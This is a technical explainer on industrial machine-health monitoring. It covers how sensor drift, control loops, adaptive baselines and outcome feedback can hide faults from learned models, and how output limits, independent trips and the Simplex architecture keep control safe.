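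*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) states the limit more generally. Each fault changes the readings in a characteristic pattern. If other faults can combine to produce the same pattern, no linear combination of the readings and their rates of change can isolate that fault while the machine is in that state. Running the machine at a different load may help if the patterns differ there, which depends on the machine. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) used an equation-counting analysis on the system that adjusts the angle of a turbine's blades, and found that the same set of faults could be separated in every operating region.

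If three identical pressure sensors all drift upwards because they share a design flaw, their readings still match. Hines and Seibert explain in the first volume (2006) of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* that models that compare duplicate sensors can't detect such a common failure during operation, while models that link different, correlated quantities can. A flow sensor and a pump-speed sensor are less likely to drift in step with the pressure sensors.

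### Three sensors that normally move together

Suppose three temperature sensors on one machine normally rise and fall together by the same amount. If an engineer subtracts each sensor's average from its reading and plots the three adjusted readings as a point in space, the healthy points lie close to a line in the direction (1, 1, 1). The model predicts the nearest point on that line, which is the average of the three adjusted readings, repeated three times.

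Now let the first sensor drift by δ while the true temperatures stay at their averages. The readings are (δ, 0, 0) and their average is δ/3, so the residuals are

δ − δ/3 = 2δ/3, 0 − δ/3 = −δ/3, 0 − δ/3 = −δ/3

The drifting sensor's residual understates its error by a third, and both healthy sensors appear to read too low. Engineers call this smearing. If the true temperature rises by δ at all three sensors, the average also rises by δ and every residual is zero, so the model treats the rise as normal however large it is.

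Monitoring systems therefore use two statistics. The squared prediction error (SPE) is the sum of the squared residuals, so it measures how far a point lies from the line. Hotelling's T² measures how far along the line the point lies, relative to the usual spread:

T² = t² / λ

Here t is the distance from the centre along the line and λ is the normal variance in that direction. With many sensors, healthy data may spread in several directions. Engineers find these directions with principal component analysis (PCA), and T² adds up one such term for each. *Statistical Batch-Based Bearing Fault Detection* (2024) applies both statistics to bearings, using T² to detect unusual amounts of variation in the familiar directions and SPE to detect variation outside them.

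The table shows what each statistic detects if the readings follow a normal distribution, each sensor has a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of sensors has a correlation of 0.98. Each limit is set so that 1 per cent of healthy readings exceed it.

| Change from the average | SPE (limit 0.18) | T² (limit 6.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor drifts by 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| All three rise by 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
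| All three rise by 4 | 0 | 16.2 |

In the first row, the drifting sensor is well within its normal range, so an ordinary high-temperature alarm would not go off, but the SPE is more than three times its limit. In the last row, only T² reacts. Neither statistic identifies the cause. A high SPE can come from a faulty sensor or a machine fault that heats one spot more than the others. A high T² can come from an overheating machine, a heavier duty, or a drift that all three sensors share.

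The faulty sensor has the largest residual in this example, but that isn't always the case. Suppose instead that the same change in load moves three sensors by 0.80, 0.50 and 0.33 units. If the first sensor drifts by δ, the residuals are about 0.36δ, −0.40δ and −0.26δ, so the second sensor has the largest residual even though it is healthy. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (Cartocci, Costante and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this by dividing each squared residual by the share of that sensor's own error that normally remains in its residual. Here the shares are 0.36, 0.75 and 0.89, and the corrected scores are about 0.36, 0.21 and 0.08 times δ², so the first sensor now ranks highest.

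When a single sensor is at fault, this correction is guaranteed to rank it highest only if the rest of the signal is zero. The guarantee holds approximately when the error is large, so it is weakest early in a slow drift. Cartocci and colleagues also require evidence to build up over at least 20 readings before they declare a sensor faulty. This filters out brief mistakes, but a healthy sensor that ranks highest every time will still be declared faulty.

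Neural networks are also subject to smearing. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) describes it as a problem for any method that uses residuals to isolate sensor faults. The third volume of the nuclear review, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2008, defines two measures of it. Auto-sensitivity is the share of a sensor's error that reappears in its own prediction, and cross-sensitivity is the share that reappears in another sensor's prediction. In the equal three-sensor example, both are one third. At an auto-sensitivity of 1, the prediction follows the drift exactly, so the residual stays at zero.

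A model can avoid auto-sensitivity by predicting each sensor from the others alone, as the network in *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection* (2024) does. If the model predicts each of the three sensors as the average of the other two, the drifting sensor's residual becomes the full δ, but the healthy sensors' residuals become −δ/2 because the bad reading enters their predictions. The fault is easier to detect, but the drifting sensor's residual is still twice the healthy ones in magnitude.

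### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability of a fault from a machine's overall vibration, measured in millimetres per second (mm/s):

score = 1.5 × (vibration − 5)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The training data ranged from 1 to 8 mm/s. At 6 mm/s, the model gives an 82 per cent probability of a fault. If a loose mounting makes the sensor rattle at 20 mm/s, the score is 22.5 and the display shows 100 per cent. If the sensor comes unplugged and reads zero, the probability is less than 0.1 per cent, so the machine appears very healthy. The formula measures the distance from the boundary between healthy and faulty, and an input far from all the training data is usually far from that boundary too.

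Many neural networks also become very confident about inputs far from their training data. The output of their basic units is often zero below some input level and rises in a straight line above it, so the whole network amounts to a set of straight-line formulas, each covering one region of inputs. Far enough out in any direction, a single formula applies, and in nearly every direction it drives the probability of some class towards 100 per cent. A decision tree instead gives the same answer at any distance beyond its last split, but that answer may be just as confident and unfounded.

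Normal-behaviour models have their own version of the problem. The 2008 nuclear study used kernel regression, which predicts what the sensors should read by averaging stored healthy examples. The most similar examples count most:

weight of an example = e^(−d² / 2h²)

prediction = sum of (weight × example) / sum of weights

Here d is the distance between the present readings and the example, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose h is 1 and the two nearest examples are at distances of 5 and 6. Their weights are about 0.000004 and 0.00000002, and weights this small mean that neither example is similar to the present state. The model then divides each weight by the sum of the weights, which removes this information. The nearest example receives more than 99 per cent of the total weight, so the prediction is nearly a copy of it. The prediction also always stays within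 the range of the stored examples, so a healthy machine at an unusually low load produces a large residual and a false alarm.

The study concludes that no nonlinear model can correctly extrapolate beyond its training data, though a linear model can if the real relationship stays linear. In practice, models may be tested only under a narrow range of conditions. *On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* notes that researchers had validated sensor monitoring for nuclear plants at steady output but had published little on plants whose output follows demand.

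Adding an uncertainty estimate to the model doesn't necessarily help, because the estimate depends on assumptions about the same data. In *Slack More, Predict Better*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) analyse the errors of virtual sensors that also estimate their own uncertainty. They write that their assumptions typically hold in a normal operating region, without extreme extrapolation.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

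An out-of-distribution score measures how different an input is from the training data, separately from the model's answer. The simplest version checks whether each reading is within the range seen in training. This catches the rattling sensor but misses new combinations of readings, such as a bearing at 85 °C under 20 per cent load, when each value is within its own range. T², SPE and the distance to the nearest training example take combinations into account. The reliability score recommended in the 2008 study is zero if any reading is outside the training range, and otherwise depends on the input's similarity to the closest stored example.

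An engineer then sets a limit, for instance one that 1 per cent of healthy inputs exceed, and decides what the program should do when an input exceeds it. The program could withhold the health estimate or switch to a simpler rule.

Such scores have limits that no better algorithm can remove. For any score and any limit,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + distance between the distributions

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The inequality follows because the inputs that raise an alarm are one such set.

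Suppose a sensor's readings follow a normal distribution and drift upwards by a tenth of their standard deviation. The total variation distance between the original and drifted distributions is then 0.04, which means that a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can flag at most 5 per cent of the drifted readings. The best test with that false-alarm rate flags only 1.3 per cent. Averaging 1,000 readings before testing raises the detection rate to 80 per cent if the readings are independent. Readings taken minutes apart usually aren't, so a real monitor would need a longer record.

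Because unfamiliar conditions and drift can both mislead a model, monitoring systems often use two kinds of check. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, distinguishes out-of-distribution detection from drift detection. Out-of-distribution detection flags individual inputs, such as readings from a pump that runs dry for a minute. Drift detection looks for lasting changes across many inputs, such as a gradual rise in a gauge's readings.

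A test can also miss a change, however large. A limit that accepts 99 per cent of healthy inputs will also accept any fault whose readings stay within the accepted region. To choose a good score, engineers have to assume how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones, and those assumptions may be wrong for a fault that nobody anticipated.

Some changes don't show up in the model's inputs. If a plant switches to cheaper bearings that fail at lower vibration, the readings may look the same as before even though the probability of failure at any given reading has risen. Leest and colleagues call this concept drift. To detect it, the plant has to compare the model's estimates with confirmed faults, which take a long time to accumulate.

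Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless, such as those from a new product that runs well. A high out-of-distribution score therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong or that the machine has a problem.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a range that has a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the true value. Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 readings that were not used in training, calculates the size of the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 2.5 °C, the software reports each new prediction as plus or minus 2.5 °C. The next reading's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within the range. The guarantee holds however crude or complicated the model is, but a poor model gets a wide range.

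The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 readings is equally probable. Drift violates this because later readings tend to have larger errors. Suppose the healthy errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, so that 90 per cent of them fall within about plus or minus 2.5 °C. If the sensor then drifts by 2 °C, only about 62 per cent of errors fall within that range, but the software still labels it a 90 per cent range.

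Readings from a healthy machine can also violate exchangeability. If all 99 readings come from one week in July, they don't show how large the errors will be in January. The guarantee also holds only on average across all conditions. If start-up accounts for a tenth of the readings, a range that contains 94 per cent of readings in steady running and 50 per cent during start-up still contains about 90 per cent overall.

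Statistical methods can partly correct for these problems. If the mix of duties has changed but each duty still produces the same errors, the software can give more weight to set-aside readings from duties that have become common. This needs some readings from every duty, and it cannot correct for a drifting sensor. Other methods widen the range whenever too many recent readings fall outside it, which restores the hit rate over time even under drift. In a health monitor, this can hide a fault, because readings outside the range are how the monitor detects one, and the range widens as the fault grows.

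### How adaptation hides a slow fault

The same problem arises when a monitor updates its idea of normal. Designers have good reasons for doing this, since seasons change, crews replace parts and a new machine runs in. A common method moves the baseline a small part of the way towards the latest reading each day:

new baseline = old baseline + a × (reading − old baseline)

Suppose a is 1 per cent and a worn bearing raises the vibration by s = 0.01 mm/s per day. Let r be the residual, the amount by which the reading exceeds the baseline. Each day the wear adds s to it and the update removes 1 per cent of it:

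r(next day) = (1 − a) × r + s

The residual stops growing when the two effects balance, at a × r = s, so r = s/a = 0.01/0.01 = 1 mm/s. Starting from zero, it follows

r(t) = (s/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^t)

where t is the number of days. The residual is 0.63 mm/s after 100 days and 0.97 mm/s after a year, and it never exceeds 1 mm/s. An alarm threshold of 1.5 mm/s is never reached, although the vibration has risen by 3.65 mm/s in that year. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would sound on day 151.

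The monitor misses any steady rise slower than *a* times the threshold, which here is 0.015 mm/s per day. Real wear often speeds up towards the end, so the alarm may still come, but with much less time to act. The same equation applies to a drifting sensor, so a baseline that adapts to harmless drift will also adapt to wear that is equally slow.

Lowering a to 0.5 per cent raises the ceiling on the residual to 2 mm/s, and the alarm sounds on day 277, but the monitor takes twice as long to adjust to a change of season. Another remedy is to limit the baseline's total movement. With a at the original 1 per cent, a limit of 1.5 mm/s would stop the baseline on day 242, and the alarm would sound on day 301.

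### Triggered and reviewed retraining

Adaptive models don't have to be updated every day. With triggered retraining, the model stays fixed until a test detects a lasting change. With reviewed retraining, a person must also approve the new version. In both cases the baseline stays fixed between updates, so a slow rise in the readings can build up enough to be visible.

This does not always work, as the same bearing shows. Suppose every retraining resets the baseline to the current vibration, and the alarm threshold is still 1.5 mm/s. If the software retrains automatically whenever the residual passes 1 mm/s, it does so about every 100 days and the alarm never sounds, because each retraining resets the residual caused by the fault to zero before it can reach the alarm threshold.

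An engineer's review can also miss drift if it compares each new baseline only with the last approved one. Suppose the engineer reviews the model every 90 days and approves any change below 1 mm/s, and the baseline rises by 0.9 mm/s between reviews. The engineer will approve every update for as long as the bearing lasts. Comparing with the original baseline would show a change of 1.8 mm/s at the second review, and the engineer would stop the update and send someone to inspect the machine.

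| Policy | When the slow rise leads to an alarm or inspection |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Day 151 |
| Baseline moves 1 per cent a day | Never |
| Baseline moves 0.5 per cent a day | Day 277 |
| Baseline moves 1 per cent a day, total movement limited to 1.5 mm/s | Day 301 |
| Automatic retraining when the residual passes 1 mm/s | Never |
| 90-day review against the last approved baseline | Never |
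| 90-day review against the original baseline | Day 180 |

So the reply is right only if someone finds the cause of the change before retraining and compares the machine with a baseline from when it was known to be healthy. The fixed baseline looks best in the table because the example contains only wear. In a plant where temperatures vary with the seasons and products change, it would also raise many false alarms.

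To find the cause, a technician can check the sensor against a portable instrument, and the operator can briefly return the machine to an earlier duty to see whether the old readings come back. If the sensor is accurate and the residual persists at the old duty, the machine itself has probably changed. Records also help. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website where visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a broken data feed, and it determines whether the engineer should wait, retrain the model or repair the feed. The drift alert is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check campaign schedules and error logs. In a plant, the equivalent records are calibration records, work orders and the production schedule.

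The new training data also need checking for faults, some of which can go undetected. In the 2008 nuclear study, researchers gave one of three duplicate level sensors an artificial drift that reached three standard deviations by the end of the training period. The sensor's correlation with the other two fell from about 0.99 to 0.64, which clearly indicated a fault. But when they froze the sensor at its average value for half the period, the correlation stayed above 0.95 because the true level hardly varied. According to the study, small drifts may also escape this check, and fault-free data may be hard to obtain just after conditions have changed.

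How often to retrain also depends on what the model is for. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a system that protects industrial controllers from attack by using a simulation of the plant to predict whether an action is safe. It sets the threshold for retraining the simulation at about 15 per cent equipment drift and proposes updating it from recent logs, which it estimates would take two to four days. To predict safety, the simulation should match a worn pump's current condition. A health monitor trained on the same logs would treat the worn pump as the standard for a healthy one. A plant that needs both can update the simulation as the machine changes and keep the health monitor fixed until a crew has repaired the machine and confirmed that it is healthy.

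## What changes when the estimate acts on the machine

A health estimate shown on a screen does not change the machine, but once a program uses it to slow a pump or open a valve, the model and the machine form a closed loop. Some of the problems with closed loops arise even before the model controls anything, because most plant machinery is already under ordinary feedback control, which changes what can be learned from the sensors.

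### How control hides wear

A heat exchanger uses steam to warm a liquid to 80 °C. Over months, deposits build up on its surfaces (fouling), and less heat passes through. If the steam valve stayed where it was, the liquid would leave gradually cooler. But a temperature controller opens the valve further whenever the outlet temperature falls below the setpoint of 80 °C. This keeps the outlet at 80 °C, so a model that monitors only this temperature does not detect the fouling.

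How much of the fouling remains visible depends on the controller. A proportional controller corrects in proportion to the present error, so it needs some error to work with. If fouling would cool the outlet by w at a fixed valve opening, the controller reduces the drop to

remaining drop = w / (1 + L)

where L is the loop gain, the degrees of correction per degree of error. With a loop gain of 9, a drop of 5 °C shrinks to 0.5 °C. Most industrial controllers also have integral action, which adds up the error over time and keeps changing the output until no error remains. The whole effect of the fouling then moves to the valve:

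extra valve opening = w / g

Here g is the temperature rise per percentage point of valve opening. If g is 0.5 °C, the valve ends up 10 points further open and the outlet temperature hasn't changed.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), integral action removes a persistent error only if the loop is stable and the actuator can still deliver the output the controller commands. A valve that is normally half open can open another 50 percentage points, enough to hide a 25 °C temperature drop caused by fouling. Once the valve is fully open, further fouling lowers the temperature. Some faults exceed what the controller can correct well before that point. *Fault-Tolerant Temperature Control of HRSG Superheaters* (2025) reports that when valves leaked at the Pareh-Sar power plant in northern Iran, steam temperatures overshot by up to 6 to 8 °C, which occasionally set off safety alarms and made operators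 intervene.

The obvious remedy is to monitor the valve. A normal-behaviour model can predict its position from the liquid's flow and inlet temperature and the steam pressure, all of which affect it. Predicting the outlet temperature from the valve position works less well, because the outlet of a well-controlled exchanger is nearly always at 80 °C in the records, so a model can score well by always predicting 80 °C. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) states more generally that feedback weakens a fault's effect and makes it harder to detect. In its experiments with a helicopter model, the detectors received the controller's commands as well as the sensor readings and found all three faults.

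*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) simulates an exchanger whose controller adjusts the temperature of the incoming hot stream instead of a valve. The paper proves that the four inlet and outlet temperatures are enough to calculate the heat transfer coefficient, which measures how easily heat crosses the surface, even when the controller's gain is unknown. The proof assumes a proportional controller and known flows and surface area. Two neural networks both recovered the coefficient well in the simulations. However, the signal can be small. With the paper's parameters and the outlet held at 391 K, the controller needs to warm the hot stream by only about 0.5 K to compensate for a 20 per cent loss of heat transfer.

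Both networks were then tested on data from the same exchanger without its controller. The network that had learned to predict the temperatures directly now predicted them poorly, while the one with the heat balance built in, which had learned only the coefficient, did better. Predictions in a plant could worsen in the same way whenever an operator switches a controller to manual.

Retuning the controller can also hide wear. In Anantharaman and colleagues' example of a simple loop, the response to a new setpoint depends on the process gain multiplied by the controller gain. If wear halves the process gain and someone doubles the controller gain, the response looks the same as before. A plant therefore needs a record of every change to the controller's settings.

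*Scalable Predictive Maintenance For Industrial Automation Equipment* (Entzminger, Morell and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from Rockwell Automation, proposes automating this kind of retuning. The model sends its predictions directly to the PLC. When it predicts that a declining machine will need maintenance, it can also adjust the controller to compensate, which could delay the maintenance. The model also continually updates its representation of the machine to match the wear. The application shows what Rockwell wants to protect, but doesn't establish that its products work this way. Compensation is often worthwhile because it keeps the product within specification. But if the controller compensates for the wear and the model starts using the worn machine as its reference, the accumulated compensation may be the only remaining evidence of wear, so it should be treated as a health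 signal with its own alarm limit.

### How a sensor error becomes a physical error

Let the exchanger's outlet thermometer have a bias b, so that

measured value = true value + b

Integral action keeps moving the valve until the measured value equals the setpoint r. Once the loop has settled,

true value + b = r, so true value = r − b

With a setpoint of 80 °C and a thermometer that reads 4 °C low, b is −4. The controller holds the reading at 80 °C, so the display looks correct while the liquid leaves at 80 − (−4) = 84 °C. Without the controller, the same thermometer would show 76 °C for a liquid at 80 °C, and an operator might well notice.

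If the bias grows slowly, the process follows it. When a thermometer drifts downwards by 0.5 °C a month, the controller warms the liquid by 0.5 °C a month to compensate, and the temperature trend on the screen stays flat. The valve opens another 8 points to heat the liquid by an extra 4 °C. Fouling worth 4 °C would open it by the same amount, so a model that monitors the valve will report a fouled exchanger, and the crew will open the exchanger and find it clean.

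*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect in a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. The controller holds the electric current at a setpoint because hydrogen production is proportional to current. In one run the current sensor began to read 2 A too high, and in another 4 A too low. Both times the controller returned the measured current to the setpoint, which left the true current 2 A below the setpoint in the first run and 4 A above it in the second.

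They also tested software that corrects the bias. It compares the measured current with the current that the control signal and supply voltage imply, estimates the bias from the difference, and subtracts it. This returned the true current to the setpoint, even when the supply voltage varied. The method works only once the current has settled, and they set it to ignore faults below 0.5 A. It also depends on the electrolyser staying the same. If ageing changed the current that a given control signal produces, the software would treat the difference as sensor bias and subtract it from a correct measurement, which would move the true current away from the setpoint.

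The derivation doesn't depend on where the measured value comes from. If a learned model acts as a virtual sensor and estimates 4 °C too low under an unfamiliar duty, a controller that relies on it will run the process 4 °C too hot. Similarly, a program that adjusts a pump's speed to hold an estimated wear rate at a limit will speed the pump up when the model underestimates wear.

### Why the outcome goes missing

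A model flags 100 pumps, 60 of which would have failed within a month. The crew repairs all 100 and none of them fails. The maintenance records now show 100 alarms and no failures, just as they would if the model had flagged 100 healthy pumps. If a developer labels these pumps as healthy and retrains the model on the records, the model learns that their vibration patterns are harmless and stops giving the warnings that prevented the failures.

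*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop and gives an example from medicine. A model predicts that a patient will probably return to hospital, the staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. The prediction looks wrong because people acted on it. Slowing a machine can make a failure prediction look wrong in the same way that repairing it can, but it is harder to tell afterwards whether the prediction was right because there is no removed part to examine.

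Part of the problem is the familiar one of bearings replaced while they still worked. For these, statisticians commonly use the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the survival rate in each period from the machines still under observation and multiplies the rates together. Say that 10 of 100 bearings fail in their first year. At the end of that year the crew replaces 40 that still work, and 10 of the remaining 50 fail in the second year. The method gives

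two-year survival = 90/100 × 40/50 = 72 per cent

Counting the 40 replaced bearings as failures would give 40 per cent, and leaving them out would give 67 per cent.

The 72 per cent is right only if the replaced bearings were no worse than the others. That assumption is reasonable when a crew replaces parts by the calendar. When a model selects them, the crew removes the bearings most likely to fail. If 30 of the 40 would have failed in the second year, the true survival rate is 50 per cent, and the Kaplan–Meier figure is 22 percentage points too high. This error grows as the model gets better at finding weak bearings. More advanced methods can correct for the selection, but they need a record of the data the model had on each bearing when the crew removed it.

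Early replacement also limits what a plant can learn about waiting longer. In *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026) studied fleets in which a crew replaces every machine at a fixed interval and also replaces any that fail in between. They point out that records from a long interval also show what shorter ones would have cost, since they include which machines had failed by each earlier date. Records from a short interval end too soon to show what a longer one would have cost. A plant that changes its bearings every 12 months can't learn whether they would last 18 unless it sometimes waits longer.

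The last part of a machine's life is the most informative. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) analyses a bearing-like wear curve in which damage grows with the cube of time. The signal at any moment depends on how fast the damage is growing, and under the study's assumptions the total information grows with the fifth power of the share of life observed. A record that stops halfway through a machine's life therefore contains about 3 per cent (0.5⁵) of the information in a full one, so a developer needs about 32 times as many such records. In the study, this is a lower limit on how many more records are needed to predict remaining life. The figures depend on the assumed curve, and wear that shows earlier would be easier to learn from.

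Past interventions can also mislead a model that recommends new ones. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) looks for the smallest change in a vehicle's settings, such as its load, that would raise its predicted lifetime enough to finish a mission. But if operators have always reduced the load on vehicles that sounded rough, the records associate low load with early failure, and a model trained on them may recommend a higher load. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) addresses this kind of selection bias by training a neural network to generate outcomes that nobody observed, such as how often a machine would have failed with less maintenance, and adding them to the training data. This can correct for the reasons behind past interventions only if they appear in the records, so it can't correct for a rough sound that no one wrote down.

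Better records also help, and they cost less. A technician can cut open the removed bearings and note whether they were damaged. This shows whether the alarm was justified, but not when the bearing would have failed. Where a breakdown is cheap and harmless, the plant can leave a few randomly chosen flagged machines running and record what happens. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to log an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of humans and ordinary machines. An engineer can then tell which slowdowns the model caused and leave those periods out of the "healthy" data.

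### Oscillation and unnecessary trips

A common response to a suspected fault is derating, which means running the machine below its normal output. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes an established method that derates by reducing its control signals when it detects a weakened actuator.

Derating usually improves the readings that triggered it, which can make the machine switch repeatedly between speeds. Suppose a worn pump vibrates at 6 mm/s at full speed, and its vibration is proportional to the square of its speed. When vibration exceeds 5 mm/s, the program slows the pump to 80 per cent of full speed, and the reading drops to 64 per cent of 6, or 3.84 mm/s. If the program is set to restore full speed below 5 mm/s, it immediately speeds the pump up again, vibration returns to 6 mm/s, and the cycle repeats until someone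 intervenes. Each change of speed adds wear and disturbs the process downstream.

Engineers usually set a lower limit for recovery than for slowing down. A recovery limit of 4 mm/s doesn't help here, because the slowed pump reads 3.84. The limit has to be below that reading, for instance 3.5 mm/s. A neater solution is to compare the reading with that of a healthy pump at the same speed. If a healthy pump reads 3 mm/s at full speed and 1.92 at 80 per cent, the worn pump reads twice the healthy value at both speeds, so slowing it down no longer makes it appear healthy. The model needs data from a healthy pump at the lower speed, though, and a plant that normally runs at full speed may have none.

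At the highest level of authority, false alarms become unnecessary trips, which are automatic shutdowns of a healthy machine. A model that checks a pump every ten minutes and wrongly trips it on one check in 10,000 will stop it about five times a year. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that such errors can cause safety incidents as well as downtime. Restarting is often harder on a machine than normal running, and after five unnecessary stops, operators may look for a way to disable the trip.

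Conventional trips often use three sensors and stop the machine only when at least two agree. A sensor that gives a false trip signal on 1 per cent of days would, acting alone, stop the machine three or four times a year. If the sensors' errors are independent, at least two of the three will give false signals on the same day about 0.03 per cent of the time, or once in nine years. Applying the same vote to three models trained on the same data would reduce false trips much less, because the models would probably make the same mistakes.

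### Output limits, rate limits and independent trips

The simplest safeguard is an output limit, such as the one that keeps the cooling pump at or above 80 per cent of its normal speed. A rate limit restricts how quickly the command may change. At 1 percentage point a minute, three minutes of faulty sensor readings can slow the pump by only 3 points, and going from 100 to 80 per cent takes 20 minutes, long enough for an operator to notice. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and a rate limit directly reduces that risk. It also delays the response to a real emergency, so the program needs a separate, faster way to respond to one.

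Limits on each command don't guarantee a safe process. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a framework in which AI agents can change the setpoints of a chemical process, and it states that the framework's own limits have this weakness. The limits restrict what an agent may request, but the process may still leave its safe range on the way to the new setpoint. Two permitted settings can also be dangerous together, such as the highest heating with the lowest flow.

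Plants therefore add independent trips. An independent trip has its own sensor, logic and means of acting, such as a second steam valve that closes when the liquid reaches 90 °C. It takes no input from the model, so it works the same way whether the model is right, wrong or frozen. A trip usually stops production, so designers would like something that acts earlier and keeps the process running.

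### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described such a method, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update software while a system was running.

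In this architecture, a complex controller, which may contain a learned model, normally runs the machine. A monitor switches control between this controller and a simple fallback controller verified by conventional means.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. With a physical machine, the monitor often can't tell whether a command is correct, so in Sha's design it checks whether the command would keep the machine in a state that the simple controller can handle. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it.

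The states that the fallback can handle form the recoverable set. A state belongs to it if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. The exchanger shows how a designer might calculate its edge. Suppose the liquid decomposes at 95 °C, and a program opens the steam valve further when a model estimates that the exchanger is fouled. If the model overestimates the fouling, the liquid can warm by up to 2 °C a minute. The monitor checks the temperature once a minute. The fallback closes the steam valve, but heat stored in the metal then warms the liquid by up to 3 °C more. The monitor must therefore switch at

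95 − 3 − 2 × 1 = 90 °C

Liquid measured at just under 90 °C at one check may reach 92 °C by the next, and the stored heat then raises it to 95 °C at most. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs a separate backup controller for each of several sampling periods, because the time between checks affects what a backup can still prevent.

The liquid's temperature alone may not describe the state well enough. If the steam has been unusually hot, the metal may hold enough heat to warm the liquid by 6 °C after the valve closes, and closing it at 90 °C is then too late. The designer can have the monitor account for the metal's temperature or always assume the worst case. The second choice is simpler, but it makes the fallback take over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*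 (2026) reviews several ways to balance caution, performance and computing time, and concludes that how designers characterise the recoverable region constrains all of them.

According to *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018), the guarantee requires the machine's state to be in the fallback's invariant set at the moment of the switch. The machine never leaves this set of states while the fallback is in control. If the set lies within the safety limits, the machine stays within them whatever the complex controller did before the switch. The designer doesn't need to know how the learned model works, which is why the architecture appeals to people who want to use one.

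The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions. Sha lists three things to verify:

- faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software
- the simple controller always runs on time
- the simple controller works correctly despite every fault that the designers have considered

The calculation also needs a valid model of the machine, and Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that no sensor or actuator fails. Shen and Wang (2025) add in *Emergency-Brake Simplex* that safety can lapse if the limits change abruptly, as they would if the plant switched to a liquid that decomposes at 85 °C.

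These assumptions are a problem for a health monitor because it has to act when a machine is worn or damaged, which is when a model of the healthy machine is least likely to be valid. A fouled or leaking exchanger may cool more slowly than the designer assumed, which shrinks the recoverable set without changing the monitor's program. RSimplex addresses part of this problem by adding a second monitor, which estimates how far the machine's behaviour departs from the design model and hands control to a more robust fallback when the departure is too large. One example is a cart that balances a pendulum while damage to its wheels increases the friction. The designer still has to know an upper limit on the effect of the damage, and the sensors and actuators have to keep working.

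Simplex also enforces only the limits the designer wrote down. A learned controller can keep the liquid below 90 °C for years while wearing out the steam valve with constant small movements, and the monitor will not intervene if no limit covers valve wear.

### When the safeguard shares the fault

With the thermometer that reads 4 °C low, the controller holds the liquid at 84 °C while the display shows 80 °C. Suppose the steam valve then sticks open and the temperature climbs. If the trip at 90 °C uses the same thermometer, it won't act until the liquid reaches 94 °C.

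| True temperature | Reading of the biased thermometer | Trip at 90 °C on the same thermometer | Trip at 90 °C on an accurate second thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 °C | 80 °C | No action | No action |
| 90 °C | 86 °C | No action | Acts |
| 94 °C | 90 °C | Acts | Has already acted |

This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a function and the safeguard against its failure. A Simplex monitor that reads the biased thermometer switches only when the true temperature reaches 94 °C, or slightly later, and the delay and stored heat can then take the liquid to 99 °C, well above the point at which it decomposes. The monitor and the fallback may both have passed every verification, because the proof assumed the sensor was accurate. An out-of-distribution check on the thermometer may not detect the fault, because 80 °C is its most common reading.

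A rough calculation shows how much an independent sensor reduces the risk. Suppose that once in 20 years the control thermometer develops a bias large enough to overheat the liquid dangerously. If the trip has its own sensor and fails on one occasion in 100, the two failures coincide about once in 2,000 years. If the trip shares the thermometer, the same fault also disables the trip, so the liquid overheats unprotected once in 20 years. If the trip has a separate sensor but 5 per cent of the thermometer faults also affect it, perhaps because a technician calibrated both against the same faulty reference, the figure is about once in 340 years. Shared causes then account for most of the remaining risk, so making the trip itself more reliable would achieve little.

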